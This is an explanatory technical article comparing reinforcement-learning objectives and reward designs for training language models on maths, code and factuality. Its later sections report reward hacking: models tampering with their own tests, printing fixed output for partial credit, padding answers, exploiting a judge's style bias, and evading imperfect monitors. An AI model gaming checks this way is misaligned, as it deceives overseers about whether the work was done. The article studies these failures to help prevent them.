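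### How GRPO weights a pass

GRPO calculates an answer's advantage by subtracting the average score of all the prompt's answers from that answer's score, then dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the scores. The further the advantage is from zero, the more the update changes the answer's probability.

With a pass/fail reward, the average is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the advantages are

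pass: (1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p)

failure: (0 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = −√(p/(1 − p))

In practice, the algorithm estimates p from the answers it samples. The table shows the advantages for a group of 16.

| Answers that pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure | Total for all passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 6.9 |
| 8 | 1 | −1 | 8 |
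| 12 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 6.9 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 | 3.9 |

A single pass counts most when passes are rare, but the passes as a whole count most when half of the answers pass.

If all 16 answers pass or all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the prompt. When each answer has a 5% chance of passing, all 16 fail 44% of the time. When the chance is 1%, all 16 fail 85% of the time. Davis and Recht (2025) point out in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that no refinement of the algorithm avoids this problem. Training needs correct answers to reinforce, and either the model or the engineer has to produce them.

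### What each algorithm maximises

Designers usually justify their choice of advantages as making updates less noisy. Davis and Recht show that the choice also determines what training maximises. For a pass/fail reward, many popular algorithms maximise an increasing function of p, the model's probability of passing a given prompt, averaged over the prompts. The slope of that function at a prompt's p is the weight that prompt receives.

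| Algorithm | Function it maximises | Slope at p = 5% | At 50% | At 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 |
| Rejection sampling | log p | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |
| GRPO, dividing by the variance | log(p/(1 − p)) | 21 | 4 | 21 |

REINFORCE, from 1992, is the simplest of these algorithms and multiplies each answer's update by its reward. Rejection sampling here means drawing answers until a fixed number pass and training only on those. The functions for both versions of GRPO assume very many samples. Implementations of GRPO add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and a larger constant brings the function closer to p.

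REINFORCE gives the same weight to a rise in pass rate from 5% to 6% on one prompt as to a rise from 50% to 51% on another. GRPO gives the first rise about 2.3 times as much weight as the second, and rejection sampling gives it about ten times as much.

But equal values don't lead to equal progress. Suppose a single adjustable number in the model sets the log-odds of passing a prompt. A small change in that number moves the pass rate p by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), so REINFORCE's gradient is about five times as large at 50% as at 5%. GRPO's is only 2.3 times as large, and rejection sampling's is larger at 5%. The extra weight on hard prompts partly makes up for how rarely they produce a pass.

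Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself. With a single prompt, the same policy maximizes all of them. This is also true with many prompts if the model is flexible enough to pass every one, though training may take a different path to that policy. The choice of function matters more when the model can improve on some prompts only by getting worse on others. Davis and Recht expect the best choice to vary by task.

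### How far GRPO can raise the success rate

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined what happens when GRPO runs for many rounds with a KL penalty. In an ideal version, where each round finds the best possible policy, the odds of passing a prompt after a round are

odds under the reference model × e^(1/(β × s))

where β is the strength of the penalty and s is the standard deviation of the scores in the previous round. Without the division by s, the factor would be e^(1/β) for every prompt, as in the formula from Lambert's lecture. The next table compares the two for β = 1.

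| Success rate before training | Ideal rate without dividing by s | Rate after GRPO's first ideal round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2.7% | 99.6% |
| 20% | 40% | 75% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% |

At a success rate of 1%, the standard deviation is only about 0.1, so dividing by it multiplies the result by about ten. In later rounds, the success rate approaches 100% on the first and third prompts but falls back to about 68% on the second.

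Mroueh proves that if the success rate settles, it settles above the reference model's rate. The proof requires a starting rate strictly between 0 and 1 and leaves out clipping, GRPO's usual limit on how far one update can move an answer's probability. Mroueh proves convergence only from starting points close enough to a stable level, and in one simulated case, with β = 5 and a starting rate of 0.1%, the rate never settled.

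Real training is much slower than the ideal version. Mroueh trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. After one pass through the training problems, its average success rate on 1,319 new problems had risen from 21% to 37.5%. Mroueh also tracked some problems individually, and the model hardly improved on those it had never solved before training, as the theory predicts.

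### Rewarding the best of several attempts

If a user can draw several answers and keep one that passes, the model needs to succeed only once. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k answers passes:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

This is a threshold reward for the whole group of answers, with the threshold at one pass. The slope of its expected value with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1). For k = 8, the slope is 5.6 at p = 0.05 and 0.06 at p = 0.5, so training for pass@8 rewards a small increase in p about 90 times as much on the harder prompt. At p = 0.5, eight attempts already include a pass 99.6% of the time.

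A simple way to train for pass@k is to give every answer in the group a reward of 1 if any of them passes. But in a group of eight, a single pass then also reinforces the seven failures. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RSPO*, call this hitchhiking. Their method gives failures no weight and multiplies each pass by an estimate of the slope. With 16 samples and k = 8, a lone pass gets a weight of 8, while eight passes get about 0.01 each. Once ten answers pass, the prompt has no further effect.

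The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on competition problems and tested it on five maths benchmarks. RSPO beat the simple group reward throughout. The simple group reward did worse as the group size k rose from 2 to 8, probably because larger groups contain more wrong answers that are rewarded for sharing a group with a right one. RSPO tended to score highest when training and testing used the same k. It also kept the model's answers more varied, and the main results held for a 7B model and for two benchmarks created after the model's release.

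### When the scores are graded

For scores between 0 and 1, the equivalent of pass@k is max@k, the expected score of the best of k answers. Zhang, Gao and colleagues compare two policies. The first averages 6 points per answer, and the better of two answers also averages 6. The second averages 5, but the better of two answers averages 7.5. A policy that scores 0 or 10 with equal chance would produce the second pair of averages. Max@2 favours this riskier policy, just as accelerating pay favours a rater who gambles.

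The weight of an answer under max@k is the average amount by which it would raise the best score among k − 1 other answers. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, use exponential utility instead. They maximise

(1/λ) × log(average of e^(λ × score))

where λ sets how much high scores dominate. (They write it as β, which here stands for the KL penalty.) As λ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average, and as λ grows, it approaches the highest score. The table shows how different objectives would weight four sampled answers.

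| Score | Score minus average | Exponential utility, λ = 4 | Max@2 | Max@4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | −0.35 | −0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.15 | −0.18 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The answer that scores 0.6 is slightly above average, so ordinary training makes it more likely. Exponential utility makes it less likely, because the answer that scores 1.0 raises the average so much that the 0.6 answer falls below it.

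This can help a model that has settled on a mediocre approach. Suppose a model chooses an option that scores 0.6 in 90% of cases, one that scores 0 in 9%, and one that scores 1 in 1%. The common option scores only 0.05 above average, but the model samples it 90 times as often as the best one. In a simple policy with one adjustable number per option, ordinary training raises the common option's probability so much that the best one initially becomes less likely. With λ = 4, the best one becomes more likely from the start.

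Jiang and colleagues prove that a large enough λ always has this effect, though progress slows if λ is too large. They also simulated a policy choosing among 100 options, which started near an option that scored 0.6, while the best option scored 1. The policy stayed at 0.6 when λ was below 4 and reached 1 when λ was 4 or more.

They then trained language models on maths problems with pass/fail rewards. For such rewards, exponential utility still puts more weight on hard prompts. The table shows average pass@1, then pass@32, on six benchmarks, in per cent.

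| Model | Before training | GRPO | Exponential utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

Two methods designed for pass@k did better on pass@32 with the 7B model, at 51.0% and 49.8%, but scored about 26% on pass@1. A third did poorly on the 1.5B model. Jiang and colleagues blame the method's lack of negative advantages, which made the model's answers less varied. Zhang, Gao and colleagues, in contrast, consider the lack of negative weights in their own method a benefit because it makes training more stable.

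Training with exponential utility did not always improve the model. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GRPO lowered average pass@32 from 27.9% to 21.0%. On the benchmark MATH-500, the model's pass@32 was 89.6% before training, 78.4% after GRPO and 83.8% after training with exponential utility. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the best policy may have been too far from the starting one.

For the Qwen2.5-Math-7B model, about 8% of problems went from never solved under GRPO to sometimes solved under exponential utility, and 3% went the other way. Another 3% went from always solved to usually solved, while only 1% went the other way. The model therefore solved more problems under exponential utility but was slightly less reliable on easy ones.

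### Choosing among the objectives

Several 2026 papers compare these objectives and propose new ones. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces MaxRL, which aims to maximise log p. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the slope of log p, which is 1/p, as a mixture of the slopes for pass@1 (with weight 1), pass@2 (1/2), pass@3 (1/3) and so on. MaxRL therefore rewards both success on a single attempt and success within several attempts.

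The number of samples limits how much MaxRL can favour rare passes. According to *RL2ML* (2026), MaxRL averages the updates for the answers that pass and makes no update if none pass. With N samples, this maximises the same mixture cut off at pass@N, which has a slope of (1 − (1 − p)^N)/p. At p = 0.1%, log p has a slope of 1,000, but MaxRL's slope with 16 samples is only 15.9.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* also extends the method to graded scores by maximising the log of the average score. This changes how much each prompt counts, but answers to the same prompt are still compared linearly, unlike with exponential utility. An early test on mazes, where shorter routes scored higher, gave encouraging results.

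In *CurveRL*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that the best objective depends on how much risk the designer wants the model to take. They also point out that early in training most prompts have a success rate p near zero, so functions of p barely distinguish a prompt the model is about to master from a hopeless one. Their method replaces p with the share of recent prompts whose success rate is the same or lower, and maximises the log of that share.

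Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained on about 53,000 maths problems with GRPO, MaxRL and CurveRL. Average pass@1 on five benchmarks was 16.1% with GRPO, 16.9% with MaxRL and 17.1% with CurveRL. Pass@64 differed more, at 32.6%, 37.7% and 39.9% respectively. It was 33.8% before training, so GRPO slightly reduced it.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, instead minimise the average number of attempts needed for a first pass, with the count capped at T + 1. This is equivalent to maximising the sum of pass@1 to pass@T. With T = 4, a small gain in pass rate on a prompt the model passes 5% of the time counts 2.8 times as much as the same gain on one it passes 50% of the time, compared with 6.9 times for pass@4 alone. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 7,500 problems. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 47.6% with their method, 45.9% with a pass@k method, 45.0% with GRPO and 43.5% with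 MaxRL.

MaxRL did better than GRPO in Sun and colleagues' experiment but worse in the one by Zhang, Xie and colleagues. The two teams used different problems, and Sun and colleagues trained on 256 prompts at a time while the other team trained on 16, so it is unclear why the results differed. Zhang, Xie and colleagues evaluated each model every 20 steps and reported its best average score, which may make all their results somewhat higher than they would be on new problems. Neither comparison is strong evidence that one objective is better in general.

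*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains why emphasising hard prompts can backfire. All prompts share the same model weights, so an update that helps with one prompt can hurt another. Suppose an update raises a hard prompt from 5% to 10% but lowers an easy one from 80% to 70%. Average pass@1 falls from 42.5% to 40%, but average pass@8 rises from 67% to 78%, because eight attempts at the easy prompt still nearly always include a pass. Training for pass@8 would therefore favour this update, even though a user who asks only once would be worse off.

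### What this means for gaming

The same weighting should strongly reinforce a rare success whether the model achieved it honestly or by cheating. This is an inference from the formulas, since the experiments above measured accuracy on maths problems and did not measure cheating. Researchers could test it by planting a known flaw in the checker and training copies of a model that differ only in their objective.

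All of these algorithms give an honest answer and a cheating answer to the same prompt equal weight if both pass. But cheating answers may make up a larger share of the passes on hard prompts. Suppose 1% of a model's answers to every prompt use a trick that always passes. The model solves easy prompts honestly 80% of the time and never solves hard ones honestly. The table shows the weight of one cheating answer in a group of 16 answers, for an easy prompt where 13 pass and a hard prompt where only the cheating answer passes.

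| Method | Weight on the easy prompt | Weight on the hard prompt | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score minus average | 0.19 | 0.94 | 5 |
| GRPO | 0.48 | 3.87 | 8 |
| MaxRL | 0.08 | 1 | 13 |
| RSPO with k = 8 | 0 | 8 | no limit |

Even the simplest method favours cheating on the hard prompt, and the others favour it more strongly. With 64 hard prompts in a round, the trick would appear on about ten. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, a trick learned on hard prompts could then spread to prompts it used to solve honestly.

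Prompts with faulty tests or wrong official answers are a particular concern because honest answers to them usually fail, which makes their success rates look like those of very hard prompts. An objective that favours prompts with a low success rate p will give a lot of weight to any answer that passes, even though that answer may be a cheat or a mistake that matches the official answer.

If the model can sometimes solve the hard prompts honestly, the extra weight also helps it learn to do so. For example, if 4% of its answers to hard prompts are honest solutions and 1% are cheats, four in five of the passes that training reinforces are honest.

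The objectives also differ on prompts that the model nearly always passes. Pass@k gives almost no reward for raising a success rate from 90% to 100%, so it adds little pressure to cheat on the last few answers. Under GRPO the pressure remains, because a single failure among 15 passes has an advantage of −3.87, even if a faulty test rejected a correct answer.

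## All-or-nothing reward compared with partial credit

A pass/fail reward gives a model nothing to learn from when every answer it samples for a prompt fails. This is common. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to write programs. In 60–70% of the groups of answers to the same prompt, every answer received the same pass/fail reward, though this count includes groups in which every program passed. Partial credit gives models more feedback, since programs that all fail usually fail different numbers of tests, but direct comparisons have produced conflicting results on whether that feedback makes models better.

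### Rewarding the share of tests passed

Li and colleagues made the most direct comparison for code. They trained three models on 3,521 programming problems and changed only the reward, which was either pass/fail or the share of tests passed. They used both GRPO and RLOO, which compares each answer's score with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows results on 403 new problems, in per cent.

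| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, pass/fail | Pass@1, share of tests | Pass@16, pass/fail | Pass@16, share of tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

A two-point difference is only about 8 problems, so each comparison is weak evidence on its own. But pass@16 was lower with partial credit in all four comparisons, and pass@1 was at most 0.3 points higher.

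Partial credit sped up early learning for the DeepSeek model under GRPO, though much less under RLOO. The models trained with the two rewards ended up able to solve nearly the same problems. For 97% of the training problems, either both the pass/fail and partial-credit versions of the DeepSeek model could solve the problem after GRPO training, or neither could.

Li and colleagues also tried two refinements with this model. Weighting harder tests more heavily gave a pass@1 of 40.4% and a pass@16 of 55.3%. Rewarding the share of tests passed for the first third of training, then switching to pass/fail, gave 40.6% and 57.8%, practically the same as pass/fail throughout. A developer limited to a short training run might still want the faster start.

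### Why the share of tests can mislead

Partial credit could add information here because programs often passed some of their tests and failed others. Among the groups whose scores differed at all, 77.5% contained at least three different scores.

Li and colleagues argue instead that the share of tests passed is a poor guide to how close a program is to being correct. In one of their problems, the program must find, for each cell in a grid of integers, the product of all the other cells modulo 12,345. One program used brute force, which meant dividing enormous numbers. It ran out of time on some inputs but still passed 84% of the tests. Another was closer to correct, needing only a small repair to fix a logical error, but passed fewer tests. Partial credit made the first program more likely and the second less likely.

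To see how much this matters, Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which every sampled program had failed at least one test. For each problem, a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote a correct reference program. One small training update based on the failed programs' partial credit hardly changed the model's probability of producing the reference program. When they added a reworded version of the correct program to the group of failed programs, the same kind of update made the reference program noticeably more likely, with either all-or-nothing or partial-credit reward.

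The updates from individual failed programs were not all close to zero, but some made the reference program more likely and others made it less likely, so they tended to cancel out within a group. By this measure, partial credit did little harm or good. The measure is narrow, though, because an update could also have made other correct programs more likely.

DeepSeek-R1 also sorted the failed programs into fixable ones, which a small change could repair, and unpromising ones, which used a different algorithm, were too slow or fitted only the tests. Both kinds were present for 318 of the 392 problems. In 36.5% of these 318, the highest-scoring unpromising program passed more tests than the highest-scoring fixable one. For 57.4% of all 392 problems, the update reinforced at least one unpromising program and discouraged at least one fixable one.

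These figures support the explanation, but they make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. In nearly two-thirds of the mixed groups, the best fixable program did at least as well as the best unpromising one. In a group of 16 programs, it isn't surprising that at least one is ranked too high and one too low. A program that uses a different algorithm from the reference may also still lead to a correct solution.

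### Rewarding programs that only run

Partial credit can also go to steps that come before passing any test. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to solve competition problems in Lua, a programming language with relatively little public code to learn from. In one version, a program earned 1 for passing all tests and 0.2 if it ran without an error but gave wrong output.

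The average reward from the 0.2 partial credit rose faster than the average reward from full passes. Many programs just printed a fixed string such as "0" without attempting the problem, often after the model had described its answer as a draft. On 105 held-out problems, two models trained this way had a pass@1 of 13.3% and 15.6%, compared with 24.8% for a model trained on pass/fail. On a second benchmark, they scored 18.6% and 20.2%, compared with 23.0%. The second result is weaker evidence because two other pass/fail runs with similar settings scored 19.9% and 21.6% on that benchmark.

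A short calculation shows why printing "0" is attractive. Suppose an honest attempt passes with probability p and crashes with probability c. Its average reward is

p + 0.2 × (1 − p − c)

while a program that prints "0" reliably earns 0.2. The honest attempt does better only if p is more than a quarter of c. If 40% of honest attempts crash, more than 10% have to pass. Under pass/fail, an honest attempt does better whenever it has any chance of passing.

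The 0.2 reward for running can also have as much effect as the reward for passing. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so if half of the programs run, half crash and none pass, the advantages are 1 and −1, the same as if half had passed. Reducing the reward from 0.2 to 0.02 would make no difference in such a group.

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, go further in this direction. Their functional reward has stages:

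| What the program does | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Has a syntax error | 0 |
| Has valid syntax | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints anything | 0.6 |
| Passes some or all tests | 0.6 + 0.4 × share passed |

Their reason is that failures differ in ways that a pass/fail reward ignores. When they tested several models on competition problems, about a quarter of the failures were programs that printed nothing. Some of these programs had read the input and computed a value and lacked only a print statement, so learning to print is progress for a weak model.

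There is very little evidence that the stages help. Sijwali and Saha trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters and tested each version on 20 prompts. The best RL version wrote valid syntax for 60% of them, up from 45% before RL, but its code passed at least one test on only one prompt. Two other RL versions fell to 15% and 25% valid syntax. The reported average rewards are also lower than the staged reward would give for that many valid programs. Sijwali and Saha call this a pilot study and note that it still needs a comparison with a pass/fail reward.

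Their stages would also reward the trick from the Lua experiment. Printing "0" earns 0.6, while a program that crashes earns 0.2. If we ignore credit for individual tests, an honest attempt earns more on average than printing "0" only if it passes more often than it crashes.

Another way to deal with rare passes is to keep the pass/fail reward and add tips to the prompt. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues did this when they trained Qwen3-4B to write Fortran. The original model solved the training problems only about once in 1,100 attempts. If the passes had been spread evenly, 97% of the groups of 32 programs would have contained none. Training with tips on common Fortran mistakes raised the model's score on a benchmark from about 0% to 15%, even when it was tested without the tips. But training on the same collection of problems did not improve two smaller models, perhaps because the problems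 were too hard for them.

### Partial credit that beat pass/fail

Wang and colleagues report the best results for partial credit. They first observe that most tests are easy. For 53% of the problems in one large collection, Qwen3-8B already passed more than 90% of the tests at least four times out of five.

Suppose a problem has 18 easy tests and 2 hard ones. Passing one of the hard tests raises a program's share of tests passed by 0.05, while failing all the easy ones, perhaps because of a formatting mistake, lowers it by 0.9. The update then mostly trains the model to avoid the formatting mistake.

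The VeRPO method divides each test's weight by the number of tests with a similar pass rate. With 18 easy tests and 2 hard ones, each group gets one unit of weight in total, so one hard test counts as much as nine easy ones. VeRPO also gives extra weight to tests that programs rarely pass. It adds a separate pass/fail reward for the whole set of tests, which is slightly lower if the model needed more attempts.

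The model had up to four attempts at each problem and saw the test results after each. The table shows pass@1 on three benchmarks, in per cent. The second row is VeRPO without partial credit.

| Reward | BigCodeBench-Hard | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass/fail with GRPO | 43.3 | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Pass/fail part of VeRPO | 44.3 | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Share of tests only | 43.5 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
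| Share of tests, plus pass/fail | 44.3 | 32.0 | 35.8 |
| Reweighted tests only | 45.2 | 31.1 | 37.6 |
| Reweighted tests, plus pass/fail | 45.7 | 33.1 | 40.4 |

Used alone, the plain share of tests passed did worse than GRPO's pass/fail reward on two of these three benchmarks, which fits the findings of Li and colleagues. Full VeRPO beat GRPO by 8.8 points on Codeforces. About 3 of those points came from other changes to the training, since VeRPO gained that much without partial credit, but the remaining 5.8 are still a large improvement.

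Weighting tests by difficulty alone worked less well than VeRPO, so VeRPO's correction for the number of similar tests seems to matter. Li and colleagues had also tried another form of weighting by difficulty alone.

Wang and colleagues found a smaller benefit when the model had only one attempt per problem, as it did in Li and colleagues' experiments. VeRPO's average lead over pass/fail GRPO was 1.3 points, compared with 3.1 when the model had several attempts. This makes the two papers easier to reconcile. Both find that the uncorrected share of tests passed is a poor reward by itself, and the large gains came from combining a corrected version with a pass/fail reward when the model could revise its work.

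### One false claim loses the whole reward

Pass/fail rewards have also done well outside code. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses one to train models to make fewer false statements. For each answer, the system retrieves related web pages, and a larger language model checks whether they contradict the answer. The answer earns 1 if the model finds no contradictions and 0 otherwise.

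They compared this with a graded reward, VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and scores it by the share of claims that the retrieved pages support. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. Lower is better in the first two rows, and higher is better in the others.

| Measure | Before RL | VeriScore | Pass/fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incorrect claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
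| Wrong answers to short questions | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval (general answer quality) | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten general benchmarks | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

The first row averages two sets of questions. On the harder set, which asks for biographies, the share of incorrect claims was 76.2% before RL, 51.7% with VeriScore and 45.8% with pass/fail. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, the average across both sets fell from 66.2% to 46.9% with VeriScore and to 37.7% with pass/fail.

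VeriScore is easy to game by padding. If 7 claims out of 10 are supported, the answer earns 0.7. Adding ten obvious truths raises this to 17 out of 20, or 0.85, although the three errors remain. Chen and colleagues found that models trained on VeriScore did add true but irrelevant statements and replaced informative details with vague generalities, which helps explain the drop in AlpacaEval. Under the pass/fail reward, padding doesn't raise the reward of an answer that still contains an error.

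The pass/fail reward has its own weakness, which is that answers with fewer claims are more likely to pass. If each claim is independently 95% likely to be right, an answer with 14 claims passes 49% of the time and one with 7 claims passes 70% of the time. After training, Qwen3-8B's biographies contained 13.6 claims on average, down from 30.0. This was mostly an improvement, because the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. But when Chen and colleagues weakened the KL penalty in one test, the model gamed the reward by writing very short, uninformative answers.

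The extreme case is an answer of "I don't know", which makes no claim that a web page could contradict and so earns the full reward of 1. A correct answer earns the same, so the reward alone gives the model no reason to answer anything. Double or nothing, the scheme for raters, pays more for a correct answer than for a skip.

The KL penalty provides that reason. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly in 20% of samples, wrongly in 70%, and with "I don't know" in 10%. Under Lambert's formula for the ideal policy, the shares of correct and "I don't know" answers grow by the same factor, and wrong answers nearly vanish. The trained model would then answer correctly about two-thirds of the time and otherwise say "I don't know". If the original model never answered correctly, the trained one would nearly always say "I don't know".

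In tests that invited the model to decline questions, the trained Qwen3-8B declined 55% of those in PopQA, a set of factual questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22% to 40%. When it had to answer every question, it did about as well as before training, so it had not lost the knowledge.

The comparison with VeriScore doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold, because the two rewards also check answers differently. Chen and colleagues therefore tried some intermediate versions. They turned VeriScore into a pass/fail reward with a threshold of 0.5, but general quality still suffered. When they instead had the contradiction-checking model rate answers from 0 to 10 rather than pass or fail them, the trained model learned to exploit its bias toward certain styles. Both the strict threshold and the check of the whole answer seem to have helped.

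Chen and colleagues describe stopping training when a model had lost more than 10% on any general benchmark. The VeriScore model lost 23% on AlpacaEval, so it is unclear whether they applied the same rule to both rewards. This makes the general benchmark results harder to interpret.

Partial credit for code is meant to fix a lack of signal, which is probably less of a problem here. A model that can't write a correct program has no easy way to pass all the tests, but a model that doesn't know a fact can pass by leaving it out.

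### Intermediate rewards that keep the best policy the same

Partial credit goes wrong when a model can collect it without getting closer to the goal. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell describe an early case where researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving towards a destination. There was no penalty for moving away, so the cyclist learned to ride in small circles near the start.

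Ng, Harada and Russell's solution, called potential-based shaping, assigns each situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, which estimates how promising it is. Moving from s to a new situation s′ adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the added reward is simply the change in potential, so the cyclist would lose on the way out whatever it had gained on the way in.

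Suppose a model revises a program over several drafts, and the potential is the share of tests that the current draft passes. If successive drafts pass 0%, 50% and 80% of the tests, the two improvements earn added rewards of 0.5 and 0.3. The finished task has a potential of zero, so stopping at 80% brings an added reward of −0.8, and the added rewards sum to zero. If the model continues to 100% before stopping, the added rewards still sum to zero, but the model also earns the ordinary reward of 1 for passing.

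Since the total is the same whatever the model does, the added rewards can't change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this, and also that any other form of added reward changes the best policy in some environments. But if the best policy under the original pass/fail reward is to cheat the tests, cheating is still the best policy with the added rewards.

Potential-based shaping doesn't help when the model writes and submits a program in one go. The only step is from the prompt to the end, so every program gets the same added reward, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the average. Partial credit that differs between finished programs, such as the share of tests passed or 0.2 for running, therefore can't be potential-based.

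When a model writes several drafts, shaping can help algorithms that learn from each step's reward, because the feedback comes sooner. It makes no difference to algorithms that use only the total reward. VeRPO rewards each draft for the tests it passes, not for the change since the previous draft, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

In *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, Yu, Wu and Ke suggest another way to separate the goal from the guidance, using two kinds of test. Pass/fail tests define the goal, which is to pass all of them. Indicative tests return a number, such as a robot's speed, and only guide the learning.

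The method compares attempts in pairs and ranks the one that passes more of the pass/fail tests higher. The indicative tests help break ties. The system uses these comparisons to learn a reward based on the indicative tests, much as developers fit a reward model to raters' choices, and then trains the policy on that reward.

Yu and colleagues prove that an idealised form of training on the learned reward never moves the policy further from the goal, provided the reward never favours an attempt over one that is closer to passing everything. In practice nobody knows these distances, so the method ranks attempts by a rule of thumb. On a set of simulated robot tasks, it matched or outperformed hand-designed rewards.

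These experiments did not involve language models. A version for code could use a single pass/fail test, whether a program passes its whole test suite, and treat the share of tests passed and the running time as indicative tests. A correct program would then always rank above the program that passes 84% of its tests. But in a group without a correct program, only the indicative tests would determine the ranking. If they ranked the 84% program above the one that needs a small repair, the original problem would return.

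## Cheating on tests in models trained to pass them

Suppose an honest attempt at a programming problem passes the tests with probability p, and a cheat passes undetected with probability c. Under a pass/fail reward, the honest attempt earns p on average and the cheat earns c, so cheating earns more whenever c is greater than p. If a cheat works 90% of the time, honest work earns more only on problems that the model solves more than 90% of the time. On a problem that the model never solves honestly, any cheat that sometimes works earns more on average.

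We should therefore expect more cheating on hard tasks, and the most on impossible ones. But training can reinforce a cheat only after the model happens to try it, and a hard task may also be hard to cheat on, in which case c falls along with p.

### Learning to cheat during training

In an experiment from December 2025, a model quickly learned a trick that always works. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website. They left a flaw in the checker that let the model's program interfere with its own tests, and they didn't tell the model about it. Before this training, the model solved only about 20% of the problems without cheating.

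Before training, the model tried the trick in 0.09% of its programs. Each round sampled 256 programs, so at first the trick turned up about once every four rounds. After 80 to 100 rounds, cheating programs outnumbered correct ones in every run. On new problems, the trained model cheated 79% of the time, and in another 14% of cases it solved the problem but tampered with the tests anyway. A model trained without the flaw cheated about 0% of the time. Once a program has disabled its tests, a correct solution adds nothing to the reward, and in some runs correct solutions became rarer towards the end.

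EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, got the opposite result. It built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of flaw and included hints about them in the problem descriptions. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to cheat very slowly or not at all, unless prompted to look for exploits. In one run, measured cheating grew about a fifth as fast as the reward, and some of that growth came from programs that weren't cheating but had bugs that incomplete tests had missed.

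The number of different tricks may explain much of the contrast. In the LeetCode experiment, one trick worked on every problem, so each success made the next more likely. If the same 0.09% of programs had been split evenly among 26 unrelated tricks, each trick would have appeared only about once in 110 rounds.

Models also differ in how readily they go from cheating in ways they were trained on to cheating in new ways. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 of 26 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in less than 5%.

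*Countdown-Code* (2026) tracked honest success separately from the reward during training. In two models, cheating began when honest success stopped improving, as one would expect if p had stalled below c. In two others, cheating began as honest success fell, but the cheating may have caused the fall.

### Penalising cheats or discarding them

The LeetCode researchers also tested ways to stop the cheating. They used a monitor to flag suspicious programs, then either subtracted a penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution or left the flagged programs out of the training update. The table shows how often the trained models cheated, with three runs per method.

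| Monitor | With a penalty | With flagged programs left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always right | About 0% | 0.9% |
| Probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity | 0% | One run of three learned to cheat |
| Another language model as judge | No run above 20% | Two runs of three learned to cheat |

With a monitor that was right only 90% of the time, the model learned to cheat in one of the three penalty runs, and the average cheating rate was 15%. The size of the penalty helps explain this. A correct program earned 3 points, plus 0.5 for proper formatting. A cheat that the monitor caught earned only the 0.5, the same as an ordinary failure, while one that it missed earned the full 3.5. Cheating therefore earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average, compared with 0.5 for failing honestly.

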